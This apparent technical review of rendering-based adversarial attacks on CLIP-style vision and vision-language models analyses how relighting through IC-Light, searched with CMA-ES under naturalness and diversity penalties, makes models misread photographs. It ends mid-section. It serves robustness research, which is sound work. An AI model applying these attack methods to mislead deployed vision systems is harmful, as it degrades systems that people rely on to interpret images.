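# Keeping rendering-based adversarial images natural and varied

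## What rendering-based attacks change, and the two ways they go wrong

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a computer vision model misreads it, while a person still recognises what it shows. The best-studied kind adds noise across the pixels that is too faint to notice. Rendering-based attacks instead change the scene's lighting or weather, the position of the camera, or the pose of an object. They pass the new scene description to a renderer, which is software that turns it into a picture, and search for settings that make the model fail. Unlike adversarial noise, which is rare outside a laboratory, low sun and odd angles are everyday conditions for cameras.

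### Why the older limit does not fit

Noise attacks limit how much the altered picture x′ can differ from the original x, which keeps the changes hard to notice. Under the L∞ limit, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, no pixel value may change by more than a small number ε. The L2 limit instead caps the square root of the summed squared changes.

A change of light can break either limit. Suppose ε is 8 levels out of 255, and the scene brightens by a fifth when a cloud moves away. A pixel at 150 rises to 180, nearly four times the allowed change, and most of its neighbours break the limit too, yet nobody would find the picture strange. Moving the camera a step to the left changes the pixel values even more, because each pixel now shows a different point of the scene. Raising ε enough to allow such pictures would also allow noise strong enough to hide the object. Pixel distance can also understate a visible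 change. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blur changes a picture greatly to the eye but little in L2.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes a perceptual threat model, in which the altered picture must be indistinguishable from the original, from an unrestricted one, in which it may look quite different as long as people still label it correctly and the classifier does not. Rendering-based attacks are unrestricted, since a viewer can see that the light has changed. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual defence of this freedom, that in practice nobody has the original at hand for comparison. But without a limit on how much the picture may change, there is no guarantee of how people will see it. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija,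 Orlov and colleagues, 2024) surveyed unrestricted attacks and found that few publications had tested their pictures on people. The later section on human viewers returns to this gap.

### From scene parameters to a wrong answer

Nearly all the attacks use the same pipeline. A list of numbers θ describes the conditions, such as the position and brightness of each lamp or the angles of the camera. The renderer R produces the picture x′ = R(x, θ). The target model f labels or describes x′, and a loss function converts the output into a number that grows as the output gets worse. A search procedure then picks a new θ, and the cycle repeats.

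Where the target is a vision-language model, the loss often comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to predict which pictures and which texts belong together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains how to turn such a pair into a classifier. One network converts the picture into a vector, and the other does the same for each candidate label, which the user usually wraps in a phrase such as "A photo of a cat". The cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and a label's vector gives a similarity s. Dividing the similarities by a temperature τ and applying the softmax function makes them into probabilities:

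$$p_t = \frac{\exp(s_t/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Here t marks the true label, and the usual attack loss is −log p_t. The temperature τ changes the scale of this loss, and therefore its balance against any penalty, even when the top label stays the same. For example, two labels with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 have probabilities of 51% and 49% at τ = 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at τ = 0.01. The wording of the labels also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the phrase alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare label names, and averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5. An accuracy figure for an attacked CLIP model therefore applies only to the labels and phrasing used to measure it.

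### Two ways to search

Gradient search needs a renderer that one can differentiate. Each round renders the picture at the current settings and computes the loss. It then works backwards by the chain rule, from the loss to the pixels and from the pixels to the scene parameters:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}\,\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \theta}$$

Finally it moves θ a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted one. Noise attacks do the same with pixels in place of θ, under the name of projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the update as

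$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

with step size α and Π for the return to the permitted set. The method is not always cheap: according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong run may need a ceiling of thousands of iterations before it measures robustness accurately.

Rendering complicates the second factor in the chain rule. Differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D supply it, but Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) observe in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* that these renderers do not simulate complex weather or moving objects. The photorealistic simulators that do, most of them based on the Unreal game engine, provide no gradient.

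CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) needs only scores. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) presents it as a method for minimising a function, so an attacker who wants to maximise the loss gives it the loss with the sign reversed.

1. Draw a batch of candidates from a Gaussian cloud, θₖ = m + σ·N(0, C). The vector m is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall size, and the covariance matrix C its shape and orientation.
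2. Render every candidate, score it and rank the batch.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best candidates, commonly the better half, with the largest weights on the top ranks.
4. Stretch C along the directions in which those candidates lay from the old centre, and blend the result with the C of earlier rounds.
5. Enlarge σ if recent moves of the centre point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

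Measuring distances from the old centre in the fourth step guards against shrinking the cloud too soon. If a single parameter has its old centre at 0 and its three best candidates at 1, 1.5 and 2, the new centre is 1.5. The candidates' average squared distance is 0.17 from the new centre and 2.42 from the old one. A method that used the smaller figure would contract its cloud just when all the good candidates lay to one side and better ones probably lay further on. Hansen calls such methods "highly susceptible to premature convergence". CMA-ES avoids this early contraction, but it still has one cloud with one centre, so a successful run normally ends around one configuration, even if a dozen others would have misled the model equally well.

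Many recent attacks use a relighting model as the renderer, typically a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it over many passes until a picture remains. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that places several light sources in a photograph. It treats the relighting model IC-Light as non-differentiable and uses CMA-ES with 20 candidates in each of up to 200 rounds, which means as many as 4,000 relit pictures for one photograph. Yet Yang and colleagues optimise their lighting by gradient through the same model. Gradients can therefore be used, but they are less convenient because sending them back through the denoising passes takes memory and access to the model's internals, while ranking candidates takes neither.

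### Artefacts and collapse

Both kinds of search keep any change that raises the loss, whether it is a plausible dusk or a burnt-out highlight that hides the object, and the highlight is often easier to reach. Such artefacts are the first way these attacks go wrong. Liu and colleagues mention overexposure and underexposure, which the randomness of the diffusion model can produce, and the hard edges in older attacks that switch light on or off inside a mask. The tested model does fail on such a picture, but the reported cause is wrong. A developer who reads that a model fails at dusk and trains it on more pictures taken at dusk will gain little if the real cause was a white patch hiding the object.

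Artefacts can also make an attack look weaker than it could be. Phute and colleagues describe the common practice of optimising an adversarial patch outside the simulator and then pasting it in. The pasted patch looks wrong because it doesn't match the scene's lighting. When the simulator lights the patch properly, its colours change and the attack fails.

The second failure is collapse, which occurs at two levels. Within one configuration, elements that should differ can merge, as when three lamps drift to the same spot and become one brighter lamp. Across runs, the search can keep arriving at the same configuration. If a study finds only one bad camera angle, readers may easily assume it is the only one, and anyone who repairs the model at that angle won't know how many others remain.

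### One objective and four forms of constraint

With some variation in notation, the attacks that try to prevent these failures maximise

$$A(f(x'), y) \;-\; \alpha\,N(x, x') \;-\; \beta\,D(\theta), \qquad x' = R(x, \theta)$$

A is the attack term, for instance −log p_t for the true label y. N is a naturalness penalty, which grows as the picture departs from the original or from what is physically plausible. D is a diversity penalty, which grows as the parts of θ become more alike. If the search learns a whole distribution of configurations, a term that rewards spread can replace D, such as the entropic regulariser in the section on camera positions. The weights α and β set how much A must increase to offset a one-unit increase in N or D, respectively. An optimiser that minimises needs all three signs reversed. If the sign of N or D is left unchanged, that penalty becomes a reward.

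The simplest alternative to a penalty is to bound the parameters. The search varies an unrestricted number q, and the attack converts it to a parameter θ = a·tanh(q) + b, which always stays between b − a and b + a. For example, a = 0.25 and b = 0.75 keep brightness between 0.5 and 1.0. Bounds add almost no computation, but they apply only to individual settings. A picture can still look wrong when every setting is reasonable, as when three moderately bright lamps overlap and wash out a face.

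A weighted penalty applies to the image itself and lets the search pass through poor images on the way to better ones. However, it doesn't guarantee a natural result. If the attack term rises fast enough, it outweighs the penalty and the artefact remains.

A hard threshold does make a promise. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the attack loss subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is a perceptual distance. One of their two attacks takes gradient steps and moves the picture back inside the limit whenever it has strayed. The other replaces the limit by a penalty with a flat region,

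$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \epsilon\big)$$

which costs nothing up to ε and grows in proportion beyond it, while the attack adjusts λ until the result complies. Inside the limit, naturalness has no value at all, so a strong search will tend to spend the whole allowance.

Selection comes last in the process. The attacker generates many candidates, discards those that fail a test of naturalness, and keeps the strongest of the rest. The test can be anything, including a person's opinion, because it does not have to be differentiable or run during the search. However, selection cannot guide the search, so the work spent on discarded candidates is wasted, and if every candidate fails, the attacker has no image to use.

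### What a weighted sum can miss

Attack strength and naturalness conflict whatever the settings of these devices, so the best one can do is find the configurations that no other beats on both counts. These form the trade-off curve. Optimizing a weighted sum of the two does not always find all of them. The following invented example has four configurations, each with an attack score (higher is stronger) and a naturalness penalty (lower is more natural).

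| Configuration | Attack | Penalty | Total at α = 0.5 | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 5 | 1 | −7 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 6 | 1 | −2 | −8 |

S is a poor choice, since Q is both stronger and more natural. Q is a sound compromise because it attacks better than R and looks better than P. But Q never has the highest total, since P's total is higher for every α below 4/3 and R's is higher for every α above 3/4, and those ranges together cover every α. Someone who tries different weights will see the answer jump from P to R and may conclude that nothing lies between them. A weighted sum misses Q because it can only select points on the outer edge, and Q sits behind the straight line joining P and R. Capping the penalty at 5 does select Q, because only Q and R qualify and Q is the stronger.

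A single success rate and naturalness score for each attack is therefore seldom enough to tell which of two attacks is better. If one is stronger and the other more natural, they may lie on the same trade-off curve. Laidlaw and colleagues compare attacks at equal perceptibility, which is a fairer test.

### Three measures of naturalness

LPIPS, the learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the altered picture with its original. Both go through a network that already classifies images. At each of several layers Zhang and colleagues take the activations, rescale them to unit length at every position, subtract one set from the other, weight the channels and square the result. They average over positions and add up the layers:

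$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

H and W are the height and width of layer l, ŷ stands for the rescaled activations, and w for the channel weights.

The evidence for the measure comes from 484,000 human judgements. In the main test, a person saw a small patch with two distorted versions of it and chose the closer one. Distances from three standard classification networks agreed with people 67 to 69% of the time, against about 63% for L2 and for SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity. The score for human agreement was 73.9%, so deep features close about half the gap between the older measures and people. The patches were only 64 pixels square, and the distortions were effects such as noise, blur, compression, warping and shifts of colour or brightness, with no new shadows cast across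 a scene. Laidlaw and colleagues ran a test closer to the present use. They asked paid online participants about seven types of adversarial change, including recolouring, and found that LPIPS matched the participants' judgements well. Laidlaw and colleagues' version of LPIPS leaves out the learned weights and the squaring, so a threshold set for one version does not apply to the other. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that better classifiers can give worse perceptual measures, and questions whether deep features are necessary.

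A more basic difficulty is that closeness to the original is not the same as naturalness. A noon photograph convincingly relit as a sunset is much farther from the original than the same photograph with a small, ugly seam. An LPIPS penalty therefore discourages the lighting changes that the attack is meant to study.

NIQE, the natural image quality evaluator, scores an image without comparing it to an original. It summarises the local contrast patterns of a set of undistorted photographs as a Gaussian, fits a second Gaussian to the image being tested, and reports the distance between the two. A low score means that the image's fine texture resembles that of ordinary photographs. NIQE does not measure objects or the direction of the light, so two shadows that fall in opposite directions under a single sun won't necessarily raise the score. Real fog may well raise it, because fog flattens contrast.

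The newest method is to have a language model that accepts pictures score them according to written instructions and a scale. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate pictures on a four-point scale for visual naturalness, physical consistency and the likelihood of an attack. The model compares each picture with a written description and with what it learned about photographs in training, so in principle it can detect the impossible shadow that NIQE misses. But it may also share weaknesses with the model under attack, and pictures that fool that model may then also fool the judge. Scores should be compared with those of unaltered photographs, which received 3.65 in that study, because using 4 as the baseline would overstate the damage.

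### Two controls

Even a perfect measure of naturalness would not show what caused the model's errors, but two comparisons can help. The random baseline uses the same renderer and parameter ranges as the attack, but draws the parameters at random. The identity control passes the photograph through the renderer with no intended change, for instance by rendering a scene again from its original camera position.

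Suppose, with invented figures, that a model labels 95% of unaltered photographs correctly, 85% after the identity control, 70% under random light and 45% under searched light. The renderer alone then lowers accuracy by 10 points, ordinary variation in light by another 15, and the search by another 25. Without the identity control, the 25-point drop from unaltered photographs to random light could come entirely from a renderer that smears detail. The 40-point drop from the identity control to searched light could likewise come from any unfamiliar light if there were no random baseline. Both controls are therefore needed to show that the model is weak against changes in light, and weaker against light chosen by the search. The subtraction is still approximate, because a change in light may more easily cause an error on a picture that the renderer has already degraded.

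Both controls need care. A diffusion model draws a slightly different picture each time it runs, so its identity control should average over several runs. A search reports the worst of hundreds or thousands of pictures, while a typical random baseline reports an average draw. If a photograph has a one-in-twenty chance of misleading the model under random light, 100 independent draws have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success. The average draw shows how much harm ordinary variation does, but to learn whether the search method itself contributes anything, one has to compare its result with the worst of an equal number of random draws.

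## Relighting a photograph with several light sources

Liu and colleagues presented their Illumination Transformation Attack at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2025. The attack adds three simulated lights to an ordinary photograph, uses a relighting model to redraw the scene under them, and moves the lights until a vision-language model misinterprets the picture. One penalty keeps the relit picture close to the original, and another keeps the lights apart. They also tested randomly placed lights, which gives a rough idea of how much of the attack's effect depends on the search.

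### Three lamps and a map of brightness

Each lamp has four settings: a position (x, y) in the picture, an intensity I and a radius r. The brightness it adds at a point z follows a Gaussian curve, and the contributions of all N lamps add up:

$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

Liu and colleagues let a lamp sit anywhere in the picture, with an intensity between 0.5 and 1.0 and a radius between 10 and 50 pixels, and they enforce these ranges with the tanh conversion. The search adjusts four numbers per lamp (two coordinates, intensity and radius), or twelve for three lamps. A lamp's brightness falls to 61% of its peak at one radius from its centre, 14% at two radii and 1% at three. This smooth fall-off avoids the hard edge that older attacks left around a lit area.

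This model is loosely based on the rendering equation, the computer graphics formula for the light that leaves a surface. The light that reaches a surface from a small real lamp weakens with the square of the distance, and also depends on which way the surface faces and what stands in between. The Gaussian depends only on distance across the flat picture, so a dog's ear and a wall three metres behind it receive the same brightness if they lie side by side in the photograph. The modelled lamps have no colour or depth, and cast no shadows of their own. F is a map of where the picture should be bright, and the relighting model IC-Light has to turn that map into believable light.

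The search uses CMA-ES and tests 20 candidates in each of up to 200 rounds. According to Liu and colleagues' supplement, it stops early if the best score hardly changes from one round to the next or does not improve for a set number of rounds. One photograph takes about 40 minutes on a GPU, or about 0.6 seconds per candidate if the run uses all 4,000.

When the search ends, the attack samples its light sources from the final Gaussian distribution. Liu and colleagues describe this as learning a distribution of lighting conditions, which they expect to improve exploration and avoid overfitting to one solution. However, nothing in their objective rewards a wide distribution. The diversity penalty keeps the light sources within one arrangement from merging, but it does not stop the search from settling on a single arrangement.

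### How IC-Light learns that light adds up

A diffusion model that relights a photograph can easily change other things too, such as recolouring a hat or smearing fine print. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2025), in *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing*, describe how they trained IC-Light (short for "imposing consistent light") to preserve such details. Their method relies on the fact that light is additive.

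Suppose a camera photographs a still object in a dark room, first with lamp A on, then with lamp B on, and then with both. If the camera records values in proportion to the light it receives, the third picture is the sum of the other two, pixel by pixel. In symbols, the picture is I = TL. Here L lists the light arriving from each direction, as a coarse map of 32 × 32 points in three colours, and the matrix T describes how the object passes that light on to the camera. It follows that

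$$T(L_1 + L_2) = TL_1 + TL_2$$

T contains the object's shape and colours and stays fixed when the light changes. A faithful relighting therefore changes only L. If a model turns a yellow hat black, it has altered T.

Brightness values in ordinary image files don't add the way light does, because the files store brightness in compressed form. With the common power of 1/2.2, light levels of 0.2 and 0.3 are stored as 0.48 and 0.58, but their sum, 0.5, is stored as 0.73, not 1.06. Most diffusion models add another complication by working on an encoded version of the picture, called a latent. The training therefore uses a small extra network, φ, that learns to combine two results in this encoded form.

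1. Take a target picture, the light L that it shows, and a second version of the same content under different light. The second version serves as the input.
2. Encode the target and add noise. The model predicts the noise from the noisy target, the input version and L. The squared error of this prediction is the ordinary training loss, with a weight of 1.
3. Split L at random into two parts, L₁ and L₂, that add up to L.
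4. Have the model predict the noise again under L₁ alone, giving ε₁, and under L₂ alone, giving ε₂.
5. Combine the two predictions with φ and compare the result with the true noise ε. This second loss has a weight of 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \lVert M \odot (\epsilon - \phi(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2)) \rVert_2^2$$

If the model recoloured the hat whenever it was given only half the light, the combined prediction would tend to miss the target, so the training discourages recolouring. The condition is weaker than exact addition because φ is learned. Because of the mask M, this loss constrains only the foreground object.

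Zhang and colleagues tested IC-Light with and without this constraint, the consistency loss. They compared the model's relit versions of 50,000 rendered pictures, unseen in training, with the correct ones. Without the loss, the average LPIPS distance from the correct picture rose from 0.103 to 0.193. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a pixel measure where higher is better, fell from 23.7 to 20.3 decibels, which means roughly twice the squared error. In their example pictures, the difference between red and blue areas sometimes vanished. A later section covers the accuracy of relighting against real photographs.

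It is less certain how much of this benefit reaches the attack. Liu and colleagues cite the released *IC-Light* models (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2024), which take a foreground object and a text description. One of the two types also takes a background, but neither takes a map of incoming light such as L. A user who wants light from the left supplies it only as the starting point for denoising, an image that is white on the left and black on the right. Liu and colleagues describe encoding their light source as an image alongside the photograph, which is consistent with this method. If they used it, the model's output can depart from the brightness map, and the splitting of L during training did not apply to maps of this kind. In that case, their claim that working through IC-Light "inherently" preserves the physics of light would be stronger than the training supports.

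In Zhang and colleagues' examples of the text-conditioned type, the model also generates new surroundings for the object it relights. If an attacked photograph went through such a model, the new surroundings could cause a wrong label instead of the light. An identity control, such as relighting each photograph under an even map with no lamps, would help separate the two causes. Liu and colleagues report no such control.

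### What the two penalties charge

The attack term is −log p_t, which CLIP computes over the 80 object names in COCO, a standard photo dataset of everyday scenes. The naturalness penalty is the LPIPS distance between the original and relit pictures, weighted by α = 0.1.

The diversity penalty works on pairs of lamps. Λᵢ is the list of the i-th lamp's four settings, δ is 50, and the weight β is 0.01:

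$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dis}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; \delta - \lVert \Lambda_i - \Lambda_j \rVert\big)$$

Two lamps that differ only in position and sit 30 pixels apart add 50 − 30 = 20 to the penalty, or 0.2 after weighting. If all three lamps are identical, each of the three pairs adds 50, for a total of 150, or 1.5 after weighting. Lamps at least 50 apart add nothing, so the penalty doesn't affect the search once every pair is that far apart.

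However, the distance combines all four settings, although they have different units and ranges. Two lamps with the same centre but radii of 10 and 50 are already 40 apart. Their penalty is only 10, or 0.1 after weighting, even though a viewer would see a single bright spot with a halo. Moving one lamp 30 pixels to the side removes the penalty, because the distance becomes √(40² + 30²) = 50. Intensity has almost no effect on the distance, since its range is only 0.5.

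Lamps can also merge without any loophole in the radius. Take two equally bright lamps with radii of 50 and centres 50 pixels apart, which the penalty treats as fully separate. Their combined brightness is 1.77 times one lamp's peak at the halfway point and 1.61 times at either centre, so they form one broad glow that is brightest in the middle. Two equal Gaussians show separate peaks only when their centres are more than two radii apart, or 100 pixels here. A penalty on the distance between centres, with a threshold that grows with the radii, would match what a person sees as separate lamps much better.

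### Penalties next to the attack term

Whether a weighted penalty of 0.2 or 1.5 matters depends on how much the search can gain by fooling the model. As the previous section explained, the temperature τ in CLIP's softmax changes the scale of that gain. Liu and colleagues' printed attack loss has no temperature, while trained CLIP models normally use about 0.01.

In an invented example, the true label has a similarity of 0.30 to the picture before the attack, and the other 79 labels each have 0.20. After the attack, the true label has dropped to 0.20 and one wrong label has risen to 0.25, so the model gives the wrong answer.

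| Quantity | No temperature | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack term before | 4.28 | 0.004 |
| Attack term after | 4.38 | 5.43 |
| Gain from fooling the model | 0.10 | 5.42 |
| Cost of two lamps 30 pixels apart | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cost of three identical lamps | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Cost of an LPIPS distance of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without a temperature, the gain from fooling the model is smaller than the penalty for leaving two lamps 30 pixels apart. Even if the similarities could take any value from −1 to 1, the attack term would only range from about 2.5 to 6.4. The search would therefore spread the lamps first, then look for a wrong answer among the remaining arrangements. With the usual temperature, the penalty for three identical lamps is little more than a quarter of the gain, so the search could accept merged lamps whenever they fooled the model and separate ones did not.

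The perceptual penalty has even less weight. An LPIPS distance of 0.5 is a large change, yet with the temperature included it offsets only about 1% of the gain. This assumes standard LPIPS. The preprint's formula omits the usual averaging and weighting, and could give much larger numbers if computed literally. Anyone who repeats the attack with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 also needs to know the temperature, because it determines how strict the penalties are.

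### The printed signs conflict

In their preprint, Liu and colleagues define the best lamps as those that maximise the attack term. They then give the complete objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pecp}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dis}}$$

where the last two terms are the perceptual and distance penalties. A search that maximised this sum would treat both penalties as rewards, and three identical lamps would earn a bonus of 1.5. The algorithm in the same preprint sorts the candidates in ascending order of the total, as a program that minimises does. In that case the penalties work properly, but the search also reduces the attack term and makes the correct label more likely. Neither reading matches the attack that the authors describe.

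In the supplement to the ICCV version, Liu and colleagues explicitly maximise the expected value of the same sum, but it has plus signs where maximising requires minus signs, so the conflict remains.

Accuracy was much lower after the search than under random lamps, so the program that produced the figures must have increased the attack term. The sign of the penalties is harder to infer. The searched pictures scored lower for naturalness than the random ones, but this would happen both if the attack outweighed a correct penalty and if a reversed penalty rewarded distortion.

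### Accuracy under random and searched light

The test used 300 COCO photographs from 30 categories, such as bananas, buses and teddy bears. Liu and colleagues picked photographs that show the object clearly, and each encoder had to choose among all 80 object names. The four encoders are versions of CLIP that differ in size and training. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also ran two earlier attacks, one that casts a shadow on the scene and one that imitates natural light. Each cell below gives the accuracy and then GPT-4o's naturalness score on a four-point scale.

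| Encoder | Unaltered | Natural-light attack | Shadow attack | Random lamps | Searched lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97%, 3.65 | 94%, 2.32 | 84%, 2.11 | 71%, 2.56 | 46%, 2.11 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98%, 3.65 | 97%, 2.14 | 82%, 1.91 | 81%, 2.24 | 64%, 2.15 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98%, 3.65 | 97%, 2.16 | 95%, 2.03 | 93%, 2.48 | 84%, 2.17 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93%, 3.65 | 93%, 2.07 | 79%, 1.78 | 67%, 2.33 | 51%, 2.15 |

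Random lamps lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 26 points, and the search lowered it by another 25. The two drops were 17 points each for Meta-CLIP, and 26 and 16 points for OpenAI's CLIP. EVA-CLIP, the most robust of the four, was the only model for which the search lowered accuracy more than the random lamps did, by 9 points against 5. The reported 54% success rate on OpenCLIP is the share of wrong answers after the attack, including the 3% of photographs that the model had already misclassified.

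The second half of the damage may be due to the number of attempts rather than the search method. The random figure appears to come from one draw of the lamps per photograph, while the search could try up to 4,000 arrangements. The risk must also be very uneven across photographs. If every photograph that OpenCLIP labelled correctly had the same chance of failing under random lamps, about 27%, twenty independent draws would fool the model on 99.8% of them, yet the full search left 46% of the photographs correctly labelled. Some photographs probably fail under many kinds of light and others under hardly any. Keeping the worst of several thousand random draws might therefore find many of the failures that CMA-ES found. Liu and colleagues did not report a comparison with an equal number of random draws, which would settle this.

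The comparison with the older attacks is also better evidence for the renderer than for the search, because redrawing the whole scene under random lamps beat both attacks without any search. On all four encoders, random lamps lowered accuracy more than either optimised older attack, although the shadow attack came within a point on Meta-CLIP. Random lamps also scored higher for naturalness in every case.

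Liu and colleagues tested those baselines outside their original setting. They cite both among methods for fooling traffic-sign recognition, and say such methods mostly target an older kind of network. They kept the original set-ups and changed only the target model. A shadow across a flat sign can hide much of the detail a classifier uses, but the same shadow on a photograph of a kitchen may leave most of it visible. The weak results on COCO therefore don't show that shadows or natural light are harmless in general.

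The authors suggest that larger models may be more resilient, and the smallest encoder lost 51 points while the largest lost 14. But Meta-CLIP and OpenAI's CLIP lost different amounts, 34 and 42 points, even though both use the ViT-L/14 architecture. These two models learned from different data, so training probably matters too, and four encoders are too few to separate its effect from that of size.

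### Is the naturalness competitive?

Liu and colleagues claim "competitive naturalness" in their abstract, a fair claim against the two older attacks. Averaged over all four encoders, the searched lamps scored 2.15, the natural-light attack 2.17 and the shadow attack 1.96. The natural-light attack scored highest on OpenCLIP, with 2.32, while the searched lamps and the shadow attack both scored 2.11. On the other three encoders, the searched lamps beat the shadow attack by 0.14 to 0.37, but beat the natural-light attack by only 0.01 on two and 0.08 on the third.

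On OpenCLIP, the searched lamps and the shadow attack tied on naturalness, but the lamps were far stronger, leaving 46% of the answers correct compared with 84% for the shadow attack. GPT-4o rated the natural-light pictures as more natural, but they lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

The preprint also claims more broadly that the attack succeeds while maintaining "a high naturalness score", but the table contradicts this. Unaltered photographs scored 3.65, and the searched pictures scored about 1.5 points less on every encoder. Random lamps alone lowered the average to 2.40, and the search lowered it by only another 0.26. Changing the penalties can therefore recover only a small part of the loss, unless the new penalties also move the search away from the kinds of light that random draws produce. The main causes must lie in IC-Light or in the ranges allowed for the lamps, and here too an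 identity control would have helped to tell them apart.

A random arrangement of lamps doesn't depend on the model under attack, so its score should be the same whichever encoder later processes the pictures. Yet the table has four different scores for random lamps, from 2.24 to 2.56. GPT-4o may have rated a different set of pictures for each encoder, perhaps only those that misled it, or its ratings may vary from run to run. In either case, a gap of 0.01 or even 0.2 between two attacks is too small to rank them by. All the scores come from GPT-4o alone, with no human ratings to check them against.

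### Captions and questions

Liu and colleagues then gave the relit pictures to six larger models that write captions and answer questions, without searching again. Each of these models uses one of the CLIP encoders as its visual part, so they tested it on the pictures they had made against that encoder. This is called a transfer attack, because it is made on one model and tried on another. GPT-4 judged how well the captions matched and whether the answers were correct, and Liu and colleagues converted its scores to percentages.

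| Model | Captions: unaltered | Random | Searched | Answers: unaltered | Random | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 69.0 | 63.7 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 45 | 40 | 19 |
| BLIP-2 with OpenAI CLIP | 75.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 63 | 48 | 38 |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP | 75.0 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 54 | 51 | 33 |
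| InstructBLIP with EVA-CLIP | 76.5 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 68 | 57 | 44 |

The first three models also use OpenAI's CLIP. Searched lamps lowered caption scores by 10 to 16 points and answer scores by 20 to 26. The shadow attack lowered them by at most 7 and 13 points, and the natural-light attack by at most 4 and 6. Searched lamps therefore also harm systems that the search never queried, and they do more damage than random lamps in every row.

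EVA-CLIP lost only 14 points as a classifier, but the two models that use it lost 21 and 24 points when answering questions. This may be because choosing the right name out of 80 is easy enough that the encoder can still recognise a teddy bear after losing the details needed to answer a question about it.

However, the pictures themselves may be partly responsible. A different light can change the correct answer to a question about the weather, the time of day or the colour of a wall, and new scenery would change even more. A model that correctly describes the relit picture would lose marks if it were scored against a description of the original. Testing with captions and questions therefore requires checking that each reference answer still holds, as well as that the main object is still recognisable. Liu and colleagues don't report checking the reference answers.

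The six models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and early 2024. They are much weaker than current systems, so the size of these drops does not indicate how newer models would perform.

### What the penalties cost

Accuracy and naturalness scores at several penalty weights would be the most useful figures for a study of constraints, but Liu and colleagues support their choice of α and β only with example pictures. They show results for α at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and for β at four values between 0.1 and 0.0001, and conclude that 0.1 and 0.01 combine naturalness with attack strength. They give no scores for the other settings or for an attack without penalties, so it is unknown how much naturalness the perceptual penalty preserved, how often the lamps would have merged without the distance penalty, or how much either penalty reduced the success rate.

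The chosen α is also the largest of the three they tried. If the penalty was as weak as the calculation with CLIP's usual temperature suggests, a weight of 1 or 10 might have improved the pictures with little downside. They may not have tried larger weights because a run over all 300 photographs took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

In tests with different numbers of lamps, the attack succeeded most often with two, although the main tests used three by default. Three lamps can nearly reproduce any arrangement of two. The intensity floor of 0.5 prevents the search from switching the third lamp off, but the search can shrink that lamp to a radius of 10 and move it to a corner. With a perfect search, three lamps should therefore do almost as well as two, or better. CMA-ES probably settles on a poor arrangement more easily when it has twelve numbers to adjust instead of eight. The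 distance penalty may also make the search harder, since it applies to three pairs of lamps instead of one. More rounds would probably not help, because the success rate levelled off by round 200, but restarting the search from several different arrangements might.

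## Choosing plausible light before the attack begins

Liu and colleagues' penalties apply throughout the search, but a large enough gain from fooling the model can outweigh them. An attacker can also make the result more natural before the search begins, by restricting the kind of change or by starting from a light that suits the picture. Yang and colleagues' attack, LightD, uses a language model to examine the photograph and choose the colours and direction of the first light. They compare it with six earlier, simpler attacks that alter brightness and colour.

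### One brightness curve for the whole picture

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) change only how light or dark each pixel is in their Adversarial Lightness Attack (*ALA*), which they presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2023. They argue that people readily accept a familiar scene under different light but immediately notice that a purple river or a green sky looks wrong.

The attack converts the picture to Lab, a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour. It then passes each pixel's lightness x, on a scale from 0 to 1, through a curve made of T straight pieces. For a pixel in the t-th piece, the new lightness is

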